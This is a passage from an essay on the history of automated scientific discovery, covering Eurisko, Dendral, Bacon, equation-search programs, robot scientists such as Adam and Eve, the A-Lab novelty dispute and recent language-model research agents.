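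The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In the first exchange of a typical battle, the enemy's 20 ships sank about 15 of Eurisko's and lost five. Three exchanges later, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. The fleet won the national tournament in July 1981, and several opponents resigned before any firing began or after a round or two.

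Some of the design relied on oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Another feature came from a lucky accident in one simulation, when a tiny lifeboat outlived the rest of a losing fleet because nothing could hit it. Eurisko then made such a ship a standard part of its designs. It also designed a ship that was useful only for destroying enemy lifeboats.

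In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if Eurisko were losing, it could leave the lifeboat in front, withdraw and repair everything else, and start the battle again, as often as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

The organisers banned repairs and changed other rules for 1982, announcing the final version only about a week before the tournament, according to Johnson. Many of the old designs were now illegal or useless, but several of Eurisko's general heuristics still worked. One was that the best choice is usually close to an extreme but not at it. This time the main ships were very fast and had no armour, and Eurisko won again. The organisers then said they would end the tournaments if it entered and won a third time, and Lenat withdrew.

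Lenat divided the credit for the 1981 win 60/40 in his own favour and said that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone. By his account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and design rules and recognised the significance of most of them, while he recognised the significance of the rest and removed errors that would have wasted a great deal of time. It was still a substantial achievement for a program. Valdes-Perez (1996), in *Computer science research on scientific discovery*, reasonably argues that a program's lack of complete autonomy is no more damning than a scientist's having co-authors.

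This is probably the closest that early work on automated discovery came to a search for attacks. Lenat called the results "loopholes" and said they had little to do with real naval design. The crew trick resembles a new instance, since it exploited one gap in one rule. The heuristic about near-extremes looks more like a new technique, since it helped under two sets of rules. I can't find a new framing in the results, because players already knew that a fleet design could exploit the rules. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar, less extreme fleet, so the main idea was within reach of other entrants.

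The conditions were also unusually favourable. The rule book completely described the world in which the fleets would fight, so a fleet that won in Lenat's simulator would win in the tournament, provided he had coded the rules correctly. Few people had explored the possible designs, and most designers relied on analogies with real warfare, which Eurisko lacked the common sense to draw. It was also always clear what counted as success.

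Lenat pointed out that a program that experiments only in a simulator can't get beyond the knowledge built into the simulator. He wrote that with a simulator based on Newton's physics, the program might find Newton's laws but not Einstein's. A search inside a simulated memory chip could miss Rowhammer for the same reason.

### The chip design

Lenat also applied Eurisko to three-dimensional computer chips, with James Gibbons, a Stanford professor, as the expert. At first Eurisko combined basic regions of semiconductor and metal, and quickly rediscovered well-known devices such as the MOSFET transistor. Lenat explained that these were "short sentences in the language we had defined". Gibbons decided that this level of description was too low, so they switched to describing paths along which current could flow. If Eurisko produced an interesting design at the new level, Gibbons would find a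 way to build it.

Heuristics about symmetry then led almost immediately to a small device that computes two logical functions, NAND and OR, at the same time. Lenat's team made it the basic building block of their later designs. About one in 500 plausible candidates was an interesting device. Not every find was practical. Johnson mentions a memory cell that would work best on the surface of a Möbius strip.

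The device seems to have been new and useful, which is more than AM achieved. But Gibbons had chosen the vocabulary, and the evaluator checked for familiar advantages, such as computing a known function in less space.

### How far to trust the accounts

There is evidence for the tournament win besides Lenat's own account. A magazine for Traveller players published the results and the winning fleet, and players still tell much the same story in *Eurisko lives*, a thread on a Traveller forum. But we have only Lenat's account of what happened before the tournament, including what he pruned and which ideas came from the program. Johnson's article relies heavily on interviews with him.

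For decades nobody could check, because Lenat kept Eurisko's code to himself and later said he had no copy. In November 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer searched for file names from the AM thesis. According to White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the search led to a public archive of old Stanford files that contained both programs, along with files for Traveller. The archive had kept them behind a password while Lenat was alive.

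Eurisko now runs again. A user called seveno4 got it working with almost no changes, and the Medley Interlisp Project's *2024 Medley Interlisp Annual Report* confirms that it runs on Medley, a revived version of the old Lisp system. But neither that report nor the instructions seveno4 published with the code in *EURISKO* say whether it has reproduced any of its original discoveries. The obvious experiment is to run the fleet search without the morning pruning.

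*Executable Archaeology* (2026) goes further with an older program. It describes a reconstruction of the Logic Theorist, a theorem prover from 1956, in which more than 99% of the code comes from a 1963 report. The reconstruction proved 16 of 23 theorems. We would learn more from a similar count for Eurisko than from another retelling of the tournament.

### HR and Graffiti

Simon Colton's program HR, named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan, took up AM's approach in the late 1990s. As *Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation* (2011) explains, HR starts with core concepts and examples. It uses production rules to build new concepts from old ones, suggests statements that relate them, and tries to prove or disprove each one.

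HR's best-known invention is the refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of divisors they have. For example, 8 has four divisors (1, 2, 4 and 8) and is divisible by 4. Colton published the idea as a machine invention, and mathematicians went on to prove theorems about these numbers. It later turned out that two mathematicians had defined them in 1990 under another name, so HR's result was an independent rediscovery.

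Graffiti, a program by the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston, had more success with mathematicians. It makes conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Fajtlowicz gave it a list of numerical properties and a collection of graphs. The program proposes that one property is never greater than another, then discards any proposal that a graph in the collection contradicts.

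Graffiti conjectured that the average number of steps between two points in a connected graph is never greater than the size of the largest group of points in which no two are directly joined. In a chain of four points, the average is about 1.7 steps and the largest such group has two points. Fan Chung published a proof of the conjecture in the Journal of Graph Theory in 1988. Valdes-Perez counts a Graffiti conjecture published in that journal among the field's real discoveries.

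Graffiti built this conjecture from two properties already on Fajtlowicz's list, without inventing any concepts. The conjecture was a short statement in his vocabulary, but it was new and worth a mathematician's time to prove.

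## Programs that found laws in data: Dendral and Bacon

Dendral and Bacon started from measurements, whereas AM and Eurisko mostly worked on examples they generated themselves. Dendral worked out how the atoms in a molecule are joined, and it helped working chemists for years. Bacon looked for an equation that fit a table of numbers. It rediscovered laws taught in school physics, and the critics often attacked it.

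### Dendral and the list of possible molecules

A group at Stanford began Dendral in the mid-1960s. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg wanted computers to help identify organic compounds, including any that a probe might find on Mars. He worked with the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, the chemist Carl Djerassi and, a little later, Buchanan.

Dendral's data came from a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into charged fragments and records a peak for each fragment's mass. A chemist may know which atoms a molecule contains without knowing how they are joined, and the number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of atoms. Ten carbon atoms and 22 hydrogens can form 75 different molecules, while 20 carbons and 42 hydrogens can form 366,319.

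Dendral dealt with this in three stages, which *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Organic Chemistry* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1980) calls planning, generation and testing. A simplified example is a compound with five carbons, ten hydrogens and one oxygen, and a total mass of 86.

1. Plan. The compound might be a ketone, which has a carbon-oxygen pair of mass 28 partway along its carbon chain. Ketones tend to break right beside this pair, on one side or the other, and the charged fragment keeps the pair. The two possible fragments both include it, so their masses should add up to 86 + 28 = 114. The spectrum has peaks at 43 and 71, which fit. Subtracting 28 from each leaves 15 and 43, the masses of a one-carbon group and a three-carbon group.
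2. Generate. Dendral lists every structure that fits the plan. There are two, because the three-carbon group can be a straight chain or a fork.
3. Test. For each candidate, Dendral predicts a spectrum and compares it with the real one. In the straight version, a hydrogen atom can move across to the oxygen while the end of the chain breaks off, leaving a fragment of mass 58. The forked version is too short for this, so a peak at 58 points to the straight chain.

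Dendral's generator lists every arrangement of the given atoms that the rules of valence allow, without repeats (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, *DENDRAL*, 1993). Valence is the number of bonds an atom forms: four for carbon, two for oxygen, one for hydrogen. The team proved mathematically that the list is complete, so the right structure was in the hypothesis space before any measurements were taken. Dendral could still miss it by making a bad plan or by ranking it too low in the test.

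This guarantee covered only molecules that obey the valence rules. Ferrocene, which puzzled chemists in the early 1950s, has an iron atom that sits between two flat rings and bonds to all ten of their carbons, so no list built from ordinary valences includes it.

Early versions of Dendral also could not list molecules with rings, only those whose atoms form branching chains. Lederberg, the mathematician Harold Brown and others later worked out how to list ring structures without missing or repeating any. So people, rather than the program, extended Dendral's hypothesis space from chains to rings, as Kekulé had extended his own.

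At first, chemists also supplied all the rules about how molecules break. A second program, Meta-Dendral, was designed to find such rules from a set of molecules with known structures and their spectra. For each peak, it worked out which broken bonds could have produced a fragment of that mass. It then started from a general rule, such as that any bond may break, and added details about the neighbouring atoms one at a time, keeping those that made the rule fit the peaks better. Finally, it removed rules that overlapped or predicted peaks that weren't there.

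Meta-Dendral rediscovered known rules for some simple compounds and then found new ones for three families of steroids, which the team published in the Journal of the American Chemical Society in 1976. The new rules were a real contribution to chemistry, whereas AM made no comparable contribution to mathematics. Each rule covers a whole family of molecules, including some that nobody has measured, so it is more like a new technique than a new instance of a known one. But every rule had the same form: a certain bond breaks in certain surroundings. The program's builders had chosen that form and the features that could be used to describe the surroundings.

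### Kepler's third law in three steps

Pat Langley started Bacon in the late 1970s and developed it with Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow. The name refers to Francis Bacon, who wanted science to build up its laws from observations. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, list three rules that did most of the work:

- if two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio;
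- if one rises as the other falls, calculate their product;
- if a quantity is nearly constant, propose that it always has that value.

Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit it once, P. In the table, D is a multiple of the Earth's distance and P is in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
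| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so Bacon calculates D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so Bacon multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so Bacon multiplies them to get D³/P². The result is within about 0.2% of 1 for all four planets, and Bacon proposes that it is constant, which is Kepler's third law.

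Bacon treats the columns it has made exactly like the ones it was given, so a few simple operators can build up complicated formulas. Given the columns D and P, though, the formula it needed here was very short. There are only nine ways to divide a power of D by a power of P using whole-number powers from 1 to 3, and a person could try them all by hand.

The early demonstrations were even easier than the table suggests. According to Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, the first version of Bacon worked on three invented planets with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, values that fit the law exactly. A later version, Bacon.3, used realistic distances for six planets. It received each planet's angle around the sun at various times, calculated the planet's speed in degrees per day, and related that speed to distance.

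Heeffer objects that another formula also fits the three invented planets perfectly: P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10. He takes Bacon's preference for Kepler's formula as a sign that the program's builders set up its rules to find that formula. The objection is less damaging than it looks, because a formula with three adjustable numbers can always fit three points like these. Kepler's law has only one, so its fit is much better evidence. The alternative also fails on the real planets, because it gives Mercury a period slightly below zero. It is reasonable for a program looking for physical laws to prefer simple products and ratios, even if its builders had Kepler in mind when they chose that preference.

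### Specific heat and other hidden properties

Bacon can't use products and ratios to handle a variable that isn't a number. If someone mixes warm mercury with cold water, for example, the final temperature depends on the two starting temperatures and the two masses, but also on which liquids they are, and Bacon can't multiply or divide by a type of liquid.

Later versions dealt with this by inventing a number for each substance. Bacon varied one quantity at a time, first the temperatures and then the masses, until it had a formula for mixing water with water. When it replaced the second container of water with mercury or alcohol, the formula kept the same form but one coefficient changed. Bacon then defined a new property of substances, which physicists call specific heat, and used these coefficients as its values. On a scale where water is 1, mercury is 0.0332 and alcohol is 0.456.

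At that stage the property explains nothing, because of course it predicts the numbers Bacon copied it from. It becomes useful when it predicts other experiments. For instance, if we mix equal masses of alcohol at 20°C and mercury at 80°C, the values measured with water give a final temperature of

(0.456 × 20 + 0.0332 × 80) / (0.456 + 0.0332) ≈ 24°C.

Bacon checked for this by changing the first substance as well. The old values still worked, so from then on it used them for any pair.

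The same method produces a voltage for each battery and a mass for each object, as Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) explain in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*. Langley et al. (1981), in *BACON.5*, add Snell's law of refraction, which describes how light bends when it passes from one material to another. The property in that case is the refractive index, one number for each material.

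Specific heat is the closest Bacon came to a new concept. Nobody had put it into the program, and once Bacon had defined it, one number per substance replaced a separate coefficient for every pair of substances. But the builders had supplied the idea that a named thing may have a hidden number attached to it, and Bacon used that idea to define voltage, mass, specific heat and refractive index.

The history of specific heat suggests that the difficulty lay in recognizing that the kind of substance mattered. The chemist Joseph Black worked out the law around 1760 from measurements that were at least 25 years old. By Bradshaw and colleagues' account, Black's predecessors commonly believed that the final temperature of a mixture depended only on the masses or volumes of the substances, even though their own data contradicted this. It seemed wrong to them that heavy mercury should affect the final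 temperature less than the same volume of water. This prejudice didn't affect Bacon because its users had put "substance" on the list of things to vary.

Bradshaw and colleagues also concede that Black was probably not working from data alone. He distinguished the quantity of heat in a body from its intensity, which a thermometer measures. They show that if a program starts with this distinction and assumes that mixing conserves the total quantity of heat, it has almost nothing left to search for. They remark that the law then becomes so obvious that it is hard to see why clever people had such trouble with it.

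Bacon was also sensitive to details its users might not think about, such as the order in which variables were changed. When the masses in the same heat experiment were varied before the temperatures, it found no law. Zytkow's successor program, FAHRENHEIT, avoided this by setting a difficult variable aside and returning to it later. It also searched for the limits of each law, raising a temperature in steps that doubled in size until the law failed, then halving the gap to find the exact point. In one simulated experiment with water at 30°C, the law held only while the mercury was between −18°C and 142°C. Outside that range, the water would have frozen or boiled. This kind of search is more useful for finding flaws because it locates where a rule that normally works stops working.

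### The objection about prepared data

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argued that Bacon leaves out the most important part of discovery, making sense of a confusing situation. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways of interpreting them, while Bacon received two columns of numbers that belonged together. In their view, Bacon works only on "hand-picked, pre-structured data", and its builders had the benefit of hindsight.

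Kepler's career supports them. In 1595 he became convinced that the spacing of the planets matched the five regular solids nested together, and he later tried to derive their distances from musical ratios. Heeffer recounts that the third law came to him on 8 March 1618, after 17 years of work on Tycho Brahe's observations. He rejected the idea after making a mistake in the calculation, then came back to it on 15 May. For most of those 17 years he had the planets' distances and periods but was looking for something else.

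Heeffer's strongest evidence concerns Snell's law. Under this law, when light passes into a given material, the sine of its angle before bending is always the same multiple of the sine afterwards. Bacon.4's users told it to work with sines, which gave it most of the answer. Three of the nine rows of data that Heeffer reproduces also contain a sine greater than 1. No angle has such a sine, so these rows must have come from a formula and not from measurements.

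Bacon would have found the wrong law of refraction from the historical data. For about 1,400 years, the standard figures came from Ptolemy. For light entering water at 10°, 20°, 30° and 40°, he gives refracted angles of 8°, 15.5°, 22.5° and 29°. The increases are 7.5°, 7° and 6.5°, and they keep shrinking by exactly half a degree through the last entry. Somebody had evidently smoothed the figures to fit a quadratic pattern then common in astronomical tables. A program that looked for the simplest formula would have found that pattern instead of the true law. Kepler noticed similar smoothing in a medieval version of the table and refused to trust it, which Bacon had no way of doing.

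### The defence, and how far it succeeds

Bacon's builders never claimed to model the whole of science. Bradshaw and colleagues say that gathering data and inventing instruments are separate parts of discovery, and that Bacon covers the path from data to laws. They also point out that people have often found laws long before anyone could explain them. Kepler had no theory to tell him what form his law should take, since Newton's theory of gravity came decades later. In 1884 Johann Balmer, a Swiss geometry teacher, heard about four wavelengths of light from hydrogen, found a formula that fitted them, and used it to correctly predict more. We still call this a discovery, though his data were about as neatly prepared as Bacon's.

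The best evidence for the defence is an experiment that Qin and Simon reported in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990). They gave 14 people the planets' distances and periods without saying what the numbers were, and recorded them thinking aloud as they looked for a law. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. Their methods resembled Bacon's, and Qin and Simon saw no sign of a special creative process in those who succeeded.

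The experiment shows that getting from the two columns to the law is ordinary problem solving. But it also supports the critics' point, because the volunteers had prepared data too. They knew that there was a law to find and that these two columns contained it. More than a quarter of them found it under those conditions, so the arithmetic was probably not the hard part of Kepler's 17 years of work.

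Chalmers and colleagues went further and argued that choosing a representation can't be separated from the rest of thinking, even in principle, so in their view another program couldn't simply choose the variables and pass them to Bacon. This seems too strong. If an instrument recorded 100 quantities and a law connected two of them, a computer could apply Bacon's rules to all 4,950 pairs in moments. Nobody would need to know beforehand which pair mattered, as long as the instrument recorded both quantities.

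Such a search would also turn up coincidences. Heeffer's example is the Titius-Bode law, an eighteenth-century formula that gives the planets' distances from the Sun as 0.4 + 0.3k astronomical units, where k is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It fits the planets from Mercury to Mars to within about 5%, and it works well as far as Uranus, where it gives 19.6 and the true distance is about 19.2. For Neptune it gives 38.8, but the true distance is about 30. Nothing in the data for the planets out to Uranus showed that the formula was different in kind from Kepler's law.

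So Simon's side is right about the last step of a discovery, and the critics are right that Bacon's successes are weak evidence about the earlier ones. For example, if Bacon were given data on how often a computer reads a row of memory and how many errors appear in the next row, it should quickly find that the two rise together. But before anyone knew about Rowhammer, there was little reason to record those errors.

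### Equation discovery after Bacon

*Automated Scientific Discovery* (Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues, 2023) traces Bacon's many descendants from the 1980s to language models. Most no longer need to hold all but two variables constant. A common method, symbolic regression, starts with a population of formulas, alters them or swaps parts between them, and keeps those that fit the data best. PySR, a popular current program, returns the best formula it has found at each level of complexity and lets the user choose.

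People still decide much of what these programs can find, and some builders treat that as an advantage. Bacon.6 relied on the user to specify which forms of equation to consider, and Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984), in *The Search for Regularity*, state that these forms define the space of laws it explores. Lagramge, a later program, lets scientists write a grammar that describes which equations make sense in their field. With such a grammar, it found equations for a cart balancing two poles that its predecessor, Lagrange, had failed to find. Programs with more freedom take longer to search, and Kramer and colleagues report that most still struggle when a problem has more than a handful of variables.

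Language models offer another way to narrow the search. In a typical system, the model reads a description of the problem and proposes a form of equation, often as a short program. Ordinary software then fits the constants to the data and returns the error to the model, which tries again. The model's knowledge of science replaces the grammar that people had to write for Lagramge.

This creates a new version of the prepared-data problem. Kepler's law appears many times in a language model's training data, so the model can produce the formula without using the numbers. Kramer and colleagues warn that the standard tests of equation discovery are also in the models' training data and that nobody has properly measured how much this affects the results.

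Shojaee and colleagues built LLM-SRBench (2025) to make recall less useful. Some of its 239 problems rearrange a well-known equation to solve for a different variable, which usually gives an unfamiliar formula. This is like solving Black's law for the specific heat of one liquid instead of the final temperature. The other problems add invented but plausible terms to known equations from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, so the complete formula shouldn't be in any textbook. The best system they tested found a formula equivalent to the right one in 31.5% of cases. It used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the score is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

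A model can solve a rearranged equation by recognising the situation, recalling the usual form and doing the algebra, but an invented term forces it to learn something from the data. In both kinds of problem, however, the system receives a short list of relevant variables with their names and measurements, as Bacon did. To meet the 1992 objection, a benchmark would have to supply many raw recordings, most of them irrelevant, and leave the system to work out which quantities were worth comparing.

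## Robot scientists and self-running laboratories

A robot scientist makes its own measurements instead of relying on users to supply them, as Bacon did. It forms hypotheses, designs experiments to test them, runs the experiments with laboratory robots, uses the results to revise the hypotheses, and repeats the process. Engineers call this a closed loop because nobody has to intervene between rounds. Having the robot collect its own data partly answers the objection about prepared data, since the builders don't know the results beforehand. But they still decide what the robot can measure and what kinds of explanation it can state.

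### Adam and the missing genes

Ross King recalls in Robohub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026) that he had the idea for a robot scientist in the late 1990s at the university in Aberystwyth, Wales. In 2009 his team presented Adam, a robot that studied baker's yeast. Cells use proteins called enzymes to speed up chemical reactions, and genes hold the instructions for making them. An orphan enzyme is one that biologists think an organism has, but whose gene they don't know. Adam's task was to find which genes code for yeast's orphan enzymes.

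It started with a model of yeast's chemistry, written as logical statements, that covered about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites (the small molecules that cells make and use). A round of work went roughly as follows.

1. Adam finds a reaction in the model with no gene attached to it.
2. It looks up genes that make the same enzyme in other organisms, then searches yeast's genes for similar sequences. Each match gives a hypothesis. One was that the gene YER152C makes enzyme 2.6.1.39, which yeast uses to produce the nutrient lysine.
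3. From the model, it works out how a strain of yeast without that gene should behave. If the strain has trouble making lysine, then adding lysine, or something the cell can turn into it, should help this strain more than it helps ordinary yeast.
4. It takes the strain from a freezer, grows it alongside ordinary yeast with and without the added metabolites, and measures how cloudy each culture is at least every half hour.
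5. A statistical test compares the growth curves, and the result counts for or against the hypothesis.

Adam could start more than a thousand such experiments a day. A technician supplied materials and removed waste, and King's team advised keeping one nearby in case something broke.

A forerunner from 2004 showed how much the choice of experiment matters. It had to rediscover parts of a pathway that biologists already understood, according to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*. Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison describe how it chose its experiments. For each possible experiment, the program works out what every remaining hypothesis predicts, estimates what it would cost to get from there to a single hypothesis, and runs the experiment with the lowest estimate. If eight hypotheses are equally likely, all experiments cost the same, and each one rules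 out half the remaining hypotheses, three experiments are enough to find the right one. Checking the hypotheses one at a time takes more than four experiments on average, and sometimes seven. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that the program's strategy cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing experiments at random.

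Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes. King's team then searched the literature on all 20 genes.

| What the literature already held | Hypotheses | Supported by Adam's growth test |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence for the hypothesis | 13 | 12 |
| Strong evidence for it | 6 | 5 |
| Another role for the gene that could explain its growth result | 1 | 1 |

Other scientists had therefore already found six of the enzymes' supposedly missing genes, but Adam's incomplete database did not list them. The team used these cases as an unplanned check on the method, and Adam's test supported five of the six.

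The gene in the last row, BCY1, had one of the strongest growth results of the 20. But biologists already knew that its protein inhibits another protein, which could account for the difference in growth. Adam had no way to consider this. *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Gower, Korovin and colleagues, 2024) explains that every hypothesis Adam could form linked one gene to one class of enzyme. It could not propose that a gene regulates something, that yeast carries out an unknown reaction, or that a new class of enzyme exists. The builders kept the model small so that Adam would propose only things it could test.

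Growth is indirect evidence, so the team also tested by hand three of the genes that Adam had linked to the lysine enzyme. The researchers purified the protein that each gene makes, mixed it with the right chemicals, and found that all three proteins carried out the enzyme's reaction. One of the genes was already in the literature, so Adam's best-supported new identifications are the other two. One of these is YER152C, whose growth result had been among the weakest to pass. Kramer and colleagues, who include King, credit Adam with identifying six genes, not 12.

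People had probably missed these genes because several do overlapping work, so a strain that lacks one of them may grow only slightly worse. Humans worked out this explanation. The University of Cambridge reports that Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir, who had helped build the model and designed the basic format of the experiments, also investigated why scientists had missed the connection.

Yeast has roughly 6,000 genes, so pairing each gene with each of the 13 enzymes gives about 78,000 combinations, which a short program could list. The critics are right that Adam's answers lay in a space its builders had defined, but nobody knew which pairs were correct, and finding out took experiments. King's team called the new knowledge modest but not trivial, which seems fair. Each gene Adam identified was a new instance, in the terms used for security flaws.

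The physicists P. W. Anderson and E. Abrahams objected that such work falls short of revolutionary science, for which they thought no mechanism could exist. Byrne, Liakata and colleagues (2009), in *Make way for robot scientists*, conceded that nobody could automate revolutionary science at the time. They argued that scientific ability is a continuum, like skill at chess, where computers improved gradually until they reached world championship level. The analogy is good evidence that programs can become much better at searching a fixed space, but weaker evidence that they can do revolutionary science, because a chess program never has to invent new pieces.

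### Eve and Genesis

King's next robot, Eve, looked for drugs. It tested some compounds from a collection, fitted a statistical model that related a compound's structure to its effect, and used the model to choose the next batch. Each batch could include compounds that the model predicted would work and compounds for which its predictions were uncertain.

In *Genesis*, Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues (2024) say Eve's most significant discovery was that triclosan, an antimicrobial ingredient in some toothpastes, blocks an enzyme called DHFR in two species of malaria parasite. Triclosan also blocks forms of the enzyme that resist existing drugs. Kramer and colleagues give more prominence to Eve's finding that an anti-cancer compound called TNP-470 acts against one of these parasites.

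Eve could propose that a certain compound would work in a certain test, but it could not propose a different enzyme to attack or a different way of testing. DHFR was already a familiar target, as the existence of drug-resistant forms shows, so the triclosan result was a new match between a known substance and a known target. King told Robohub that Eve "optimises a process, rather than doing pure science", and that most automated laboratories do the same.

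Genesis, the successor at Chalmers University in Sweden, has the more ambitious aim of improving a model of the whole yeast cell. It is designed to have about 1,000 tiny computer-controlled growth chambers, whereas most biology laboratories have fewer than ten comparable devices. Twelve of the chambers were working in 2024. When Gower and colleagues revised their account in February 2026, they still listed fully connecting the software to the hardware as a next step.

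The Genesis software can represent five kinds of fact: that a metabolite is present in part of the cell, that a gene is active, that a protein complex is available, that a class of enzyme is available, or that a reaction is running. From these it predicts whether yeast will survive the loss of a gene. When it predicts death and the real yeast lives, a theorem prover works backwards to find missing facts that would let the simulated yeast live. Tiukova and colleagues report 2,094 candidate hypotheses from this process.

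The software can therefore describe more than Adam's could, but it can't yet describe how genes regulate one another. Gower and colleagues think it needs to, because of the gaps in its predictions, and they plan to extend the model themselves, much as Dendral's team added rings.

Tiukova and colleagues also assert that language models "solve the predicate invention problem" (naming useful new relations), but they report no experiment on this. A language model can suggest relations that biologists have already named, such as "regulates", but it is unclear whether it can supply one that nobody has named.

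### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders by mixing ingredients and heating them. Its targets were compounds predicted to be stable by calculations from Google DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database. Software trained on published recipes proposed the ingredients and temperatures, and other software adjusted recipes that failed. The system could propose a new way to make a target, but the list of targets came from outside.

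In 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. To judge success, the system directed X-rays at each powder. Crystals scatter X-rays into a pattern of peaks, and software compared each powder's pattern with the one expected from the target.

Two groups of chemists, at Princeton and University College London, reviewed the products and concluded that none was a new material. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, argue that automatic analysis of X-ray patterns is not yet reliable. They also found that the calculations behind the targets gave every element its own positions in the crystal, but in real materials two elements often share the same positions at random. The shared version is frequently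 a known compound, and its X-ray pattern can look much like the predicted one. If the software considers only the orderly version, the better explanation is not among its candidates, as with BCY1, and it will report a new compound when the robot has made an old one.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the laboratory, answered the first criticisms in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the results. According to Chemistry World, he accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better than the software had, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not what people could do with its samples.

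The journal later published a correction. A summary, *Author correction an autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, explains that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues also removed the word from the title of their paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. A manual re-analysis, which reviewers checked, upheld 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. The original abstract gives 41 successes, however, and Leeman and colleagues discuss 43.

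The two sides still disagree about what was in some of the powders, but the correction withdraws the larger claim. A robot that makes 36 of its intended compounds with little help is useful, whether or not chemists had made them before. But absence from a database is a poor test of novelty. Adam had the same weakness, and 30% of its hypotheses were already known. King's team, however, searched the literature and disclosed the overlap in the original report.

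A weak evaluator does more damage when real discoveries are rare. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 compounds, ten of which are new, and its test accepts all ten but also wrongly accepts 5% of the rest. The laboratory will announce about 60 new compounds, about 50 of them mistakenly. Making more compounds will produce more announcements, but they will be no more reliable.

### Laboratories driven by language models

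Language models let a system propose almost any hypothesis that fits in a sentence, a wider range than earlier systems could propose. The best-known examples are Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, which both appeared in Nature in May 2026. Each uses several agents that read papers and suggest ideas. In Co-Scientist, the agents also criticise one another's suggestions and rank them in a tournament.

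In one early test, Co-Scientist rediscovered how certain pieces of DNA that form their own protein shells spread to so many species of bacteria. Its top answer was that these pieces pick up tails from different viruses, since the tail determines which bacteria a virus can enter. The laboratory that posed the question had already confirmed this answer by experiment, as its report, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, explains. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) notes that the research question was old. The match is impressive, but people had already identified the puzzle and stated it clearly.

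The systems in the Nature papers went further. When asked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, Co-Scientist suggested KIRA6, which nobody had tested against that cancer. In cell tests, it killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells. Robin looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste, and chose ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, to do this. Treated cells took up 1.89 times as much material as untreated ones. Robin then suggested measuring gene activity, and found a threefold rise in the activity of a gene already linked to the disease.

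Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine assessed both systems in a commentary for the same journal. Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026) reports that he found the confirmed hypotheses largely recombine facts already in the literature, and that he left open whether such systems can do more. His description fits the examples. Combining known facts can still produce a new framing, as it did with SQL injection, which gave people a new kind of flaw to look for. But the ripasudil result adds only one more drug to try for one disease.

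Neither system ran its own laboratory. King's group has come closer with a system that combines language models, logical rules and robots, described in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026). Pattern-finding software turned a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast into 1,933 hypotheses, each linking the level of an amino acid to a trait such as resistance to a poison. Language models designed the experiments and robots carried them out, while people prepared solutions, moved some plates and files, and reviewed safety.

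The report covers nine hypotheses, one of which the system checked against existing data. The effect on resistance went in the predicted direction in three cases, went in the opposite direction in three, and was unclear in the others. The level of the nutrient inside the cells also changed as predicted in only one case, in which adding the amino acid arginine made caffeine more harmful to yeast. Brunnsåker and colleagues say several of the effects are new, but it seems no one outside the team has checked that yet.

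Nine tests for 1,933 hypotheses is a small fraction, and it is likely to shrink as ideas become easier to generate. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the new bottleneck in science.

### Unexpected results

Physical experiments can turn up things that nobody put into the system. King's team found an example when they reused Adam's data to compare how fast different yeast strains grow. Of the strains that lacked a gene, a few grew much more slowly than ordinary yeast, but most grew slightly faster. This calls into question the common assumption that evolution has tuned ordinary yeast to grow as fast as possible. It was people who thought to make the comparison and saw why the result mattered. Adam had recorded the evidence, but its hypotheses were all about enzymes, so its software did not flag the pattern as odd.

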